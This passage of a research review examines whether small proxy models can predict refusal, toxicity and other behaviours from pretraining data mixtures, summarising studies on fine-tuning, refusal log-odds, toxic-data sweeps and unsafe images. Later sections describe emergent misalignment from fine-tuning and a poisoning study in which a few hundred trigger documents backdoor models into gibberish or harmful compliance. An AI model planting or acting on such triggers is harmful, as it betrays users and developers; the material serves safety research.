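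In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models can be used to make such comparisons. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. They trained each billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Their main measure was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better at a billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds.

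Ranking corpora by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result for so little compute, since training a model of that size at the same ratio of tokens to parameters takes roughly 2% of the compute needed at the target size. Eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one size. Predictions from small models improved on some benchmarks when Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with measures based on the probabilities of the answers.

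The success rate of the predictions varied a lot between benchmarks. Very small models could rank corpora for an easy set of science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the experimenters used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves. The rate of a behaviour might be as easy to predict as the science scores or as hard as BoolQ, and we can't tell which from an average over ten benchmarks.

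Some wrong picks are unavoidable because the large models' scores also vary between seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation was as high as two percentage points on most benchmarks. With three seeds per corpus, the difference between the mean scores of two such corpora has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead on a single benchmark may be chance.

Most of the 25 corpora differ in their sources or filtering, not just their proportions. Four leave out part of a collection called Dolma, such as its code or its Reddit posts, and three blend Dolma with another collection at 25%, 50% and 75%. A developer making small changes to a mixture's proportions would be comparing much more similar candidates, and would probably pick the better one less often.

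### Whether rankings survive fine-tuning

All of these comparisons used base models, but users talk to assistants, which have been fine-tuned. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of the pretraining mixture last through supervised fine-tuning in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. Web text made up 25%, 45% or 65% of the data, and the rest was code and curated sources. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data and tested it on 20 benchmarks before and after.

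For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after. They did the same for confidence, the average probability that a model gave to its chosen answer.

| Average correlation before and after fine-tuning | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Confidence | 0.66 | 0.41 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means that about 70% of pairs of mixtures keep their order. Ranking mixtures by the base model's accuracy is therefore modestly better than guessing. Extrapolating from small to large models can add further errors.

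The results behind these averages also vary widely between benchmarks. Accuracy on commonsense and science questions carried over fairly well at both sizes. But at 240 million parameters, the correlation was −0.31 for WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, and −0.34 for MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. These negative correlations may be noise, because with only nine mixtures a correlation must be at least about 0.67 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

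The opposite trends for accuracy and confidence are more interesting for behaviour. Fan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reorganises confidence more in larger models, even as it preserves more of the differences in accuracy. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two model sizes and one fine-tuning dataset. But a good correlation for one outcome does not guarantee a good correlation for another, even on the same questions and the same models. Fan and colleagues did not test safety.

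They also compared ordinary web text with FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational content. They measured calibration as the correlation, across benchmarks, between a model's accuracy and its confidence. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the filtered text improved the smaller base model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, but the correlation dropped from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the correlation rose by 0.16, so a developer who used the smaller model to choose the data would have predicted the wrong direction for both changes.

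The size of these swings is uncertain because this category contains only four benchmarks. The measure is also weaker than calibration in the usual sense. A model with accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50% and confidences of 80%, 85% and 90% would have a perfect correlation despite being overconfident by 40 points each time.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can be dishonest. It might give the correct answer a probability of 90% in a multiple-choice test, then agree with a user who believes a different answer. A regression that predicted calibration from the mixture would therefore help predict one part of honesty, the expression of uncertainty, but not sycophancy or deception.

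### What carries over to propensities

The design of these experiments transfers well to behaviours such as refusal, because it doesn't require the outcome to be a capability. A developer could train proxy models on varied mixtures, repeat some runs with new seeds, fit a Gaussian process to the noisy refusal rates, and count how often it ranks unseen pairs of mixtures correctly.

The two-step methods transfer less easily, because they rely on checkpoints that take little compute to evaluate. A developer can test any base-model checkpoint on science questions, but would have to post-train it before measuring an assistant's refusal rate. Chen, Huang and colleagues also discarded checkpoints that did not beat random guessing by a clear margin. Refusal has no random-guessing baseline, so a rate of 2% may be a real tendency or the effect of a few odd prompts.

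A higher benchmark score is always better because each question has a right answer, but the mixture with the highest refusal rate is often not the one the developer wants. The developer could set separate limits for refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Checking those limits requires predicting the actual rates, so ranking the mixtures is no longer enough.

Benchmark scores also tend to improve as models grow, despite the exceptions that Lourie and colleagues found, so a developer can reasonably expect them to keep improving beyond the largest proxy. A developer has no similar expectation for a propensity such as refusal. A larger model may refuse more often because it detects more disguised requests for harmful help, or less often because it identifies more alarming-sounding requests as harmless. The direction of the change could depend on the mixture itself.

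## Theory: how smooth probabilities become uneven behaviour rates

A model's loss and its refusal rate both depend on the probabilities it gives to tokens. A small change in the pretraining mixture usually shifts these probabilities, and therefore the loss, only a little. But as the mixture keeps changing, the refusal rate may hardly move at first and then climb steeply. Part of this unevenness comes from how researchers convert probabilities into rates, and a better choice of scale can reduce it. Another part comes from the model itself, which may learn almost nothing from a kind of text until that text exceeds a certain share of the mixture.

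### From log-probability to a right or wrong answer

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a benchmark score stops following training compute. They studied multiple-choice tests, where four steps lead from the model's output to the score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, measured against everything it could write next.
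2. Exponentiating this number gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the combined probability of the options on offer gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The model scores one if that share is the largest, and zero otherwise.

For five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how strongly each question's value at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step leaves the correlations unchanged, because exponentiating keeps the values in the same order. After the third step, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high, and the fourth step, which marks each answer right or wrong, lowered the correlations further.

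The third step has this effect because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, one wrong option 0.01 and two others 0.005 each. The correct answer has half of the total, and the model scores one. After more training, the correct answer doubles to 0.04, but the first wrong option rises to 0.05 and the other two stay the same. The correct answer's share drops to 40%, and the score drops to zero. A forecaster could therefore predict the 0.04 exactly and still get the score wrong.

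The model is certain to be right only if the correct answer's share exceeds one half. If that share is 0.4 on a question with four options, the model is right when the three wrong options split the remaining 0.6 evenly and wrong when one of them has all of it.

A smoother score does not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the options' shares and a perfect answer. It tracked compute about as badly as the shares themselves, since it is calculated from them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it.

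Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. The effect of each shift on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to beating the correct answer. This may partly explain why Lourie and colleagues found smooth trends on fewer than half of their tasks. But a benchmark's average can be more regular than its individual questions. The power law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about two percentage points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it.

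All of these results describe models that differ mainly in compute. A change in the data mixture could easily shift the probabilities of the alternative answers more than a change in compute does. On TruthfulQA, for example, the most probable alternative to the correct answer is often a popular misconception. A larger share of forum posts might make both the correct answer and the misconception more probable, and the score would depend on which gained more.

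### Refusal against many ways of complying

A request for help has no fixed list of possible answers, so the model can refuse in several wordings and comply in many more. *SDialog* (2025) shows this difference in the first token of answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The token "I", which opens most of that model's refusals, had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most probable first token on harmless requests, "Here", had a probability of only 0.26.

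For a borderline request, a model might give "I" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "Here" 0.25, "To" 0.20 and "Sure" 0.15. "I" leads to a refusal and the others to compliance, so the model refuses if it always writes its most probable token. A new pretraining mixture with more tutorials might raise "To" to 0.50 and lower "Here" and "Sure" to 0.05 each. The probability of "I" is still 0.40, but the model now complies because "To" is more probable.

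Sampling answers at random avoids this flip, since about 40 in 100 would be refusals under either mixture. But because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, training text that makes helpful answers more probable still makes refusals less probable, even if the refusals in the training data stay the same.

The total probability of refusal also covers many wordings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates it by adding up the probabilities of a list of refusals that includes "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". A single wording is a weaker guide. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the log-probability of "I can't" had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that it was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one about 76% of the time. A base model's loss on a set of written refusals has the same limitation, because it may be high only because the model would refuse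 in other words.

### Log-odds and the refusal rate

The log-odds of refusal are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses. They are zero when refusing and complying are equally likely, and negative when complying is more likely. *Steering to Say No* (2026) calculates a version from the first token alone by comparing the total probability of refusal-related tokens such as "Sorry" with that of all other tokens.

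Suppose a set of prompts has normally distributed log-odds of refusal with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses whenever a prompt's log-odds exceed zero. The refusal rate is then the fraction of the bell curve above zero. If a change in the data mixture raises every prompt's log-odds by one, the whole curve moves right by one.

| Mean log-odds of the prompts | Refusal rate | Expected refusals in 500 prompts | Log-odds of the rate |
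|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7 | −6.6 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11 | −3.8 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 79 | −1.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 250 | 0 |

The first step adds about 2 percentage points to the rate, the second about 14 and the third about 34. The increases grow without any sudden change inside the model. More prompts lie near the middle of the curve than in its tail, so each step moves more of them across zero.

This is why fitting on the log-odds scale may help. Suppose that mixtures with 2%, 3% and 4% documents about AI give mean log-odds of −2, −1 and 0. A developer who has tested only the first two and extends a straight line through their refusal rates predicts 29.5% for the third, but the true rate is 50%. Converting the two rates to log-odds, extending the line there and converting back gives 60%, which roughly halves the error. Predictions made this way also stay between 0% and 100%.

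The 60% figure is still wrong because the log-odds of the overall rate are not the average of the prompts' log-odds. A developer can compute each prompt's log-odds from the model's probabilities and average them directly. In this example those averages lie exactly on a line, though with a real model they might not. The exponential mixing law uses a similar change of scale, but researchers have tested it on losses, not on the log-odds of refusal.

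The spread of log-odds across prompts also affects the refusal rate. With a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, the refusal rate is 15.9%, the same as with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A mixture that made the model more cautious about some prompts and less cautious about others could therefore raise the refusal rate sevenfold without changing the average log-odds.

Converting rates to log-odds works badly near 0% and 100%. With 500 prompts, going from 250 refusals to 251 changes the log-odds by 0.008, while going from one to two changes them by 0.7. If there are no refusals, the log-odds are minus infinity, and at a true rate of 0.135% (the first row of the table) about half of all 500-prompt tests would find none. A common fix is to add half a refusal and half a compliant answer to the counts. But the result then depends on the size of the test, since zero refusals give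 log-odds of −6.9 with 500 prompts and −5.3 with 100. Errors by the judge also matter more near 0% and 100%. If the judge mistakes 1% of compliant answers for refusals, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as about 1.1%.

Benchmark scores near random guessing are similarly unreliable, so *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits its power law only to runs at least five percentage points above chance. A developer who did the same for a rare behaviour might have to discard most of the swarm. Calculating log-odds from the model's probabilities avoids the zero counts, but this works only if the chosen tokens actually lead to refusals.

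### Thresholds in what a model learns

In the refusal example, the model's tendencies change steadily and only the refusal rate changes unevenly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where the learning itself is uneven. They used templates to write short biographies of 320,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web text in different proportions, trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, and asked the models to complete sentences about the people.

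When biographies made up 10% to 20% of the training tokens, the models got 0.4% of the facts right, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about three percentage points at the higher shares, so variation between runs does not explain the pattern. Longer training did not help at low shares. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

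Gu and colleagues also found this transition in validation loss, which improves with any increase in the probability of the right answer. If the transition in accuracy came only from strict marking, which counted an answer as correct only if every token matched, the loss would have improved steadily at low shares too. Without the loss results, these accuracies could be another effect of measurement, since they resemble the refusal rates in the table above.

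Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and that training spends it where it reduces the loss most. Web text offers diminishing returns. If the loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α) for a model of capacity M, an extra unit of capacity reduces it by Aα·M^(−(α+1)), which shrinks as the model grows. Facts of equal frequency offer a constant return, because the last fact is worth as much as the first. With a share r of biographies, in which each fact appears with frequency p, the model should start storing facts only when

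r · p > (1 − r) · Aα · M^(−(α+1)).

Below that point, storing a fact reduces the total loss less than even the least valuable use of capacity on web text, so an ideal learner stores no facts. Above it, facts are the better use of additional capacity. For small shares, the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)), a power law in model size.

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies widely varying frequencies and recorded how rare a biography could be before accuracy fell below 80%. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, and they measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear about 14 times less often.

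The most striking support comes from an experiment that removed data. A 410-million-parameter model trained on data with 20% biographies learned almost nothing about the 1.28 million people in them (0.4% accuracy). Keeping only 720,000 of the people, with the share still at 20%, made each biography appear more often and raised accuracy to 39.8%. With 800,000 people, accuracy was 1.2%. Most of these larger models were trained only once, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 40 points.

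A threshold like this is a serious problem for a swarm of small proxies. If every proxy is below it, the regression will estimate that the biographies have no effect, even though the large model might learn nearly all of them. Converting the scores to log-odds would not help, because the small models contain almost no trace of the facts.

Smooth mixing laws can still fit the loss on broad domains. A domain such as web text contains facts and skills with many different thresholds, and the many small jumps add up to a curve that looks smooth. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* builds its smooth law on the capacity argument of Gu and colleagues, and *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* bases its theory of limited skills on a similar argument. Gu and colleagues expect transitions to be less visible in varied real data, but they think individual facts still have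 thresholds.

A model's description of itself may be affected because it is partly factual. The model could learn from documents who trained it, what it is called and whether it can browse the web, just as it could learn where a person works. If those documents were too rare, a small increase in their share might change nothing, while a larger one might change the model's answers abruptly. Gu and colleagues did not test this.

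Even if such a threshold exists, it is probably far below 30%. In the experiment, the 30% share was split among 1.6 million separate facts, so each fact took up about 0.00002% of the training tokens. If documents about AI made up 0.1% of the tokens and repeated the same 100 facts, each fact's share would be about 50 times as large. Other parts of a self-description, such as a denial of feelings, are closer to habits than to facts, and post-training can instil them directly.

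Refusal could still have a threshold, even though it is more like a rule than a list of facts. Gu and colleagues found similar transitions when they mixed examples of two procedures into the training data: calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers. On the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorised the possible questions.

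### Why average loss can miss a disposition

Whether a model refuses or complies may depend on one or two tokens near the start of its answer. Suppose that 100 of the million tokens in a validation set are the first word of a refusal, and that a new mixture raises the model's probability for each from 0.01 to 0.90. The model would go from almost never refusing those requests to nearly always refusing them. The loss on each of the 100 tokens would fall by 4.5, but the average loss over the set would fall by only 0.00045. In the three-domain experiment of Ye and colleagues, the exponential law's typical error on web text was 0.008, about 18 times that decrease.

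Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that important changes in behaviour can be concentrated in a small share of token positions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared three pairs of base and assistant models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and found clear shifts at only 5% to 7% of positions. The shifted tokens were often words of style or refusal, such as "However" and "cannot", while words carrying factual knowledge mostly stayed the same.

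*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems left token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% or 98% of positions, depending on the training method. The team then had the base model write solutions, but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As they replaced more tokens, the base model's accuracy approached that of the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions, so not every kind of training concentrates its changes on a few tokens.

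In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how such tokens affect safety. They chose the 50 tokens whose probabilities differed most between the assistant and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions, among them "I", "cannot" and "assistant". They then made these tokens more probable at every step while the base model answered harmful requests. The share of successful attacks fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they boosted 50 random tokens instead, the share was 35.0%.

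The intervention was very strong, multiplying each chosen token's odds relative to an ordinary token by about 150. When Wang and colleagues blocked the 50 tokens completely, the attack success rate rose only to 41.5%, so the model could still avoid harmful answers without them. The experiment is good evidence that a few tokens can control the outcome, but weaker evidence that changing the pretraining data would act through the same tokens.

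Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether averaging a model's token probabilities discards useful information. They trained neural networks to predict a model's later benchmark scores from its earlier ones. One version also had the model's probability for each of 256,000 validation tokens, another also had their average, and a third had neither. On all ten benchmarks in their detailed comparison, the version with individual probabilities had a lower error than the version with neither. The version with the average had a higher error than the version with neither on eight of the ten.

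Over 66 tasks, the error with separate tokens was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve based on average loss. That comparison overstates the gain from using separate tokens, because the network also had the first fifth of each run's scores. The three-way comparison is fairer, and it often showed only a small gain. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the error fell from 3.2 points to 2.6. The tasks tested capabilities, so the gain for a behaviour such as refusal could be larger or smaller.

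### Training loss and emergent misalignment

Loss on the text that instils a disposition can closely track that disposition. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the loss on the bad examples with the resulting behaviour. In most of the combinations of model and dataset it tested, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of that loss fell.

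They studied one case in more detail by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, with different learning rates and schedules. Language models scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). They also compared every pair of runs and recorded the largest margin by which the run with the lower loss nevertheless scored as better aligned. The table gives the results for questions about harmful topics.

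| Number of questions | Correlation between loss and alignment score | Largest gap against the trend (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.44 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 4.1 |
| 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 |

Loss seems to explain about 19% of the variation in alignment scores when the models are tested on 24 questions, and about 71% when the same models are tested on 320. The extra questions make the scores less noisy, and noise in either quantity weakens a correlation. The models answered each question 100 times, which suggests that the small sets were noisy mainly because they had too few different questions, not too few answers to each one. A developer who tested a swarm on two dozen prompts could wrongly conclude that a behaviour has little to do with the training data.

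Sample size had a less consistent effect on other question sets. On general user questions, the correlation rose only from 0.42 with 24 questions to 0.51 with 200. On the 24 questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, it was already 0.83, but the run furthest from the trend was 16 points away. Individual runs can therefore have large errors even when the correlation is high.

These results are encouraging for prediction, but they address a much easier problem than choosing a pretraining mixture. Each comparison held the model and dataset fixed, so the loss mostly measured how thoroughly a run had learned the same bad advice. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the share of that advice in a larger mixture. The content of the data also mattered in ways that loss cannot measure. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused more misalignment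 than fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones, and even the upvoted answers caused some.

They also compared each misaligned model with the base model that its assistant version came from. On the two larger sets of questions, the two models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 across questions. Some of the base model's tendencies on particular questions may therefore survive both post-training and harmful fine-tuning, but this correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

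## Sweeps of toxic and unsafe data

Very few researchers have trained models with several different shares of one kind of data and measured a behaviour at each share. The experiments that come closest to giving a mixing law for behaviour varied either the share of toxic forum posts in a language model's pretraining data or the share of unsafe pictures in an image generator's training data.

### Toxic text in pretraining

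In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different seeds at each step. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

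Under this design, if a model with more 4chan text does worse, the cause cannot be that it had less clean text. But the share of toxic text, its amount and the length of training all rise together. In an ordinary mixture with a fixed token budget, 4chan posts would replace other text, and the curve might look different.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. Perspective API, an automated rater, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Base models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. At a share of 10%, the score was higher than the clean model's on both collections, rising from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

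The order reversed when Li and colleagues tried to remove the toxicity. One of their methods was activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations along it while the model writes. Steered models became less toxic as the 4chan share rose to 10%. Beyond 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. With weak steering, the ToxiGen score was 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the model with 10% 4chan.

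Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to include the loss. The clean model needed strong steering to get its ToxiGen score down to 19.8, and its loss was then 2.88. With weak steering, the 10% model had both a lower ToxiGen score and a lower loss, at 2.65.

Steering is less common than ordinary post-training, so the results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) matter more to a developer. Lower scores are better.

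| 4chan share | ToxiGen after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after SFT | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

The SFT scores differ by at most about two points, which could be noise between runs. After DPO the differences are 12 and 17 points, which are much less likely to be noise.

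A developer who fitted a regression to the base models would choose 0% 4chan, which is the worst share in every column of this table. Adding more proxies or measuring them better would make the developer more confident in this wrong choice, but measuring the proxies after post-training would reveal the mistake.

Li and colleagues argue that toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which post-training can suppress with fewer side effects. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). The classifiers were slightly more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean one, and more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers. This supports the argument but doesn't explain why the curve turns up again after 10%. Perhaps the base model's growing tendency to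 write toxic text eventually outweighs the gain in control.

Li and colleagues also tested compliance with harmful requests, which is distinct from toxicity. They used 200 requests and an attack that searches for text to defeat a model's safeguards. The attack succeeded on 46% of requests with the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% with the strongly steered 10% model. The difference has a standard error of about five points, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit extends to compliance. Tice and colleagues cite the toxicity result as consistent with their own finding that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved alignment more than removing discussion of misaligned AI did.

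### Unsafe images and the Hill curve

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion parameters. They started from 7.94 million synthetic images, of which an automated classifier had labelled 96,000, or 1.2%, unsafe. They lowered this share by removing unsafe images and raised it by duplicating unsafe images or using fewer safe ones. Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, and the same classifier labelled the results.

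| Training images | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Among the four large datasets, the rate rises quickly at first and then levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a Hill curve, a formula that pharmacologists use for the response to a drug:

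q(p) = q₀ + E · pⁿ / (Kⁿ + pⁿ).

Here p is the unsafe share of the training images and q is the unsafe share of the outputs. When p is zero, q equals q₀, and it can rise by at most E. At p = K, it has risen by half of E. The exponent n sets the steepness. When n is 1, the curve rises fastest at the start, and when n is 5, it stays almost flat until p approaches K and then rises sharply. The fitted values were q₀ = 16.6%, E = 10.6 percentage points, K = 1.2% and n = 1.16, with an R² of 0.94. A straight line had an R² of 0.70, and formulas based on the square root and logarithm of p had 0.88 and 0.87, respectively.

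The R² of 0.94 is not strong support for the Hill curve, because the seven models cover only four different shares, and a curve with four coefficients can pass almost exactly through the average result at each. The remaining error is the spread among models with the same share, such as 20.6%, 21.5% and 23.5% at a share of 1.2%. No function of the share can explain that spread, so 0.94 is the highest R² any such function could reach. The Hill curve would reach it whatever the true curve looks like between the four shares.

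A simpler formula does equally well. With p in per cent, the exponential law

q(p) = 26.3 − 9.7 · exp(−0.65p)

also has an R² of 0.94, with only three coefficients. It stays within half a percentage point of the Hill curve from 0% to 9.6%. The data give no reason to prefer the Hill curve to the law that Ye and colleagues use for loss.

Friedrich and colleagues trained two models on data with 9.6% unsafe images. They included one when fitting the curve and used the other to check it. The curve predicted 26.3% for the second model, and the result was 26.2%. Because both models had the same share of unsafe images, this checks whether the size of the dataset matters, but not whether the curve can predict the result for a new share.

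A later run with 0.6% unsafe images is a better test of the Hill curve, which predicts a rate of 19.9%. The run gave 18.4%, but on a subset of the prompts where other models scored 0.6 to 1.0 points lower than in the main results. After adjusting for that difference, the curve was off by less than a point, or roughly one standard error. A straight line between the 0% and 1.2% results predicts 18.6%, which is about as accurate. The start of the curve is also uncertain, because the 0% model had average rates from 14.5% to 19.3% when trained with five different seeds.

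### Proportion, count and exposure

When a dataset's size is fixed, a higher unsafe share also means more unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues separated the effect of the share from that of the number by changing the size. They first kept the share at 1.2% and shrank the dataset from 7.9 million images to 1 million, which left about an eighth as many unsafe images. The rate of unsafe outputs did not change significantly, going from 20.6% to 21.5%, though it should have fallen if the number of unsafe images determined it. At 100,000 images the rate rose to 23.5%, which the team attributes to the lack of variety in so small a dataset.

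They then kept the same 96,000 unsafe images and cut the number of safe ones, which raised the unsafe share from 1.2% to 9.6%. Unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so at this scale they depended on the share of unsafe images rather than the count.

Exposure is harder to rule out. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or 25.6 million images in all, which is about three passes through the larger dataset and about 26 through the smaller one. The model with the higher share therefore also trained on unsafe images about eight times as often, counting repeats.

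The run with 0.6% unsafe images helps separate the effect of their proportion from the effect of their number, because it continued to 200,000 steps. Over the second half of training, the number of unsafe images it had trained on doubled, but its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By the end, it had trained on as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model had by 100,000 steps, when that model's rate was 20.0% on the same prompts. This 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9, so the nearly flat rate over the second half is stronger evidence that the proportion matters more than the number, though it comes from a single seed.

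In the same runs, the models with 0%, 0.6% and 1.2% unsafe images all had rates of about 33.5% at 25,000 steps. The expected order appeared in both seeds only from 50,000 steps onwards, so a developer who relied on a 25,000-step proxy run would have concluded that small shares have no effect.

Some behaviours in language models depend on the number of pretraining documents that demonstrate them, rather than on those documents' share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents,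 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If a developer trained a small proxy with these documents at the largest model's percentage, the proxy's 12 billion tokens would contain only about 11 of them. The proxy would show no effect, and the developer would wrongly predict that the large model was safe.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Refusal can therefore also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, at least when a rare phrase triggers compliance.

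The two results are compatible if the effect of the examples depends on how much other data competes with them. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against writing gibberish after the trigger. Safe images do compete with unsafe ones, because both can match similar prompts. By this reasoning, the share of examples should matter for a model's response to ordinary harmful requests, since the training data contain both refusals and helpful answers to them. The number of examples may matter more for a fact about the model that only a few documents mention, such as its name. Nobody has directly tested whether share and number matter differently in these two cases.

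### From images to language

Unsafe training images had a noticeable effect only on adversarial prompts, which made up 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts. On those, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% when no training images were unsafe to 29.2% when 9.6% were. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe images, with no clear trend. A test of this size could miss a change of half a percentage point, but not one as large as the change on adversarial prompts.

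The height of the curve therefore depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of safe and adversarial prompts, the 0% and 9.6% models would have differed by about five points instead of ten. A mixing law for a refusal rate that pooled harmful and harmless requests would likewise depend on the ratio of the two.

A category's share of the unsafe images also did not predict how much more often it appeared in the outputs. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images, and nudity made up 27.9%. But when unsafe images rose from 0% to 1.2% of the training data, the share of outputs showing weapons or drugs rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the share showing nudity rose by 1.8. A regression that treats "unsafe" as one domain could therefore mispredict the outputs when the mix of categories changes.

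The error might be small once the effect has levelled off. The two models trained with 9.6% unsafe images had total rates of 26.4% and 26.2%, although their blends of categories were quite different. For one of them, Friedrich and colleagues had drawn duplicates equally from all nine categories.

These experiments are good evidence that changing a share of the training data can change a model's outputs, and that the change may not show up on ordinary prompts. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because the image generator had no way to decline a prompt, so its unsafe rate partly measures whether it could draw the content. Nudity and sexual content responded most to the share of unsafe data, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity depends on specific visual knowledge, while hate depends more on context.

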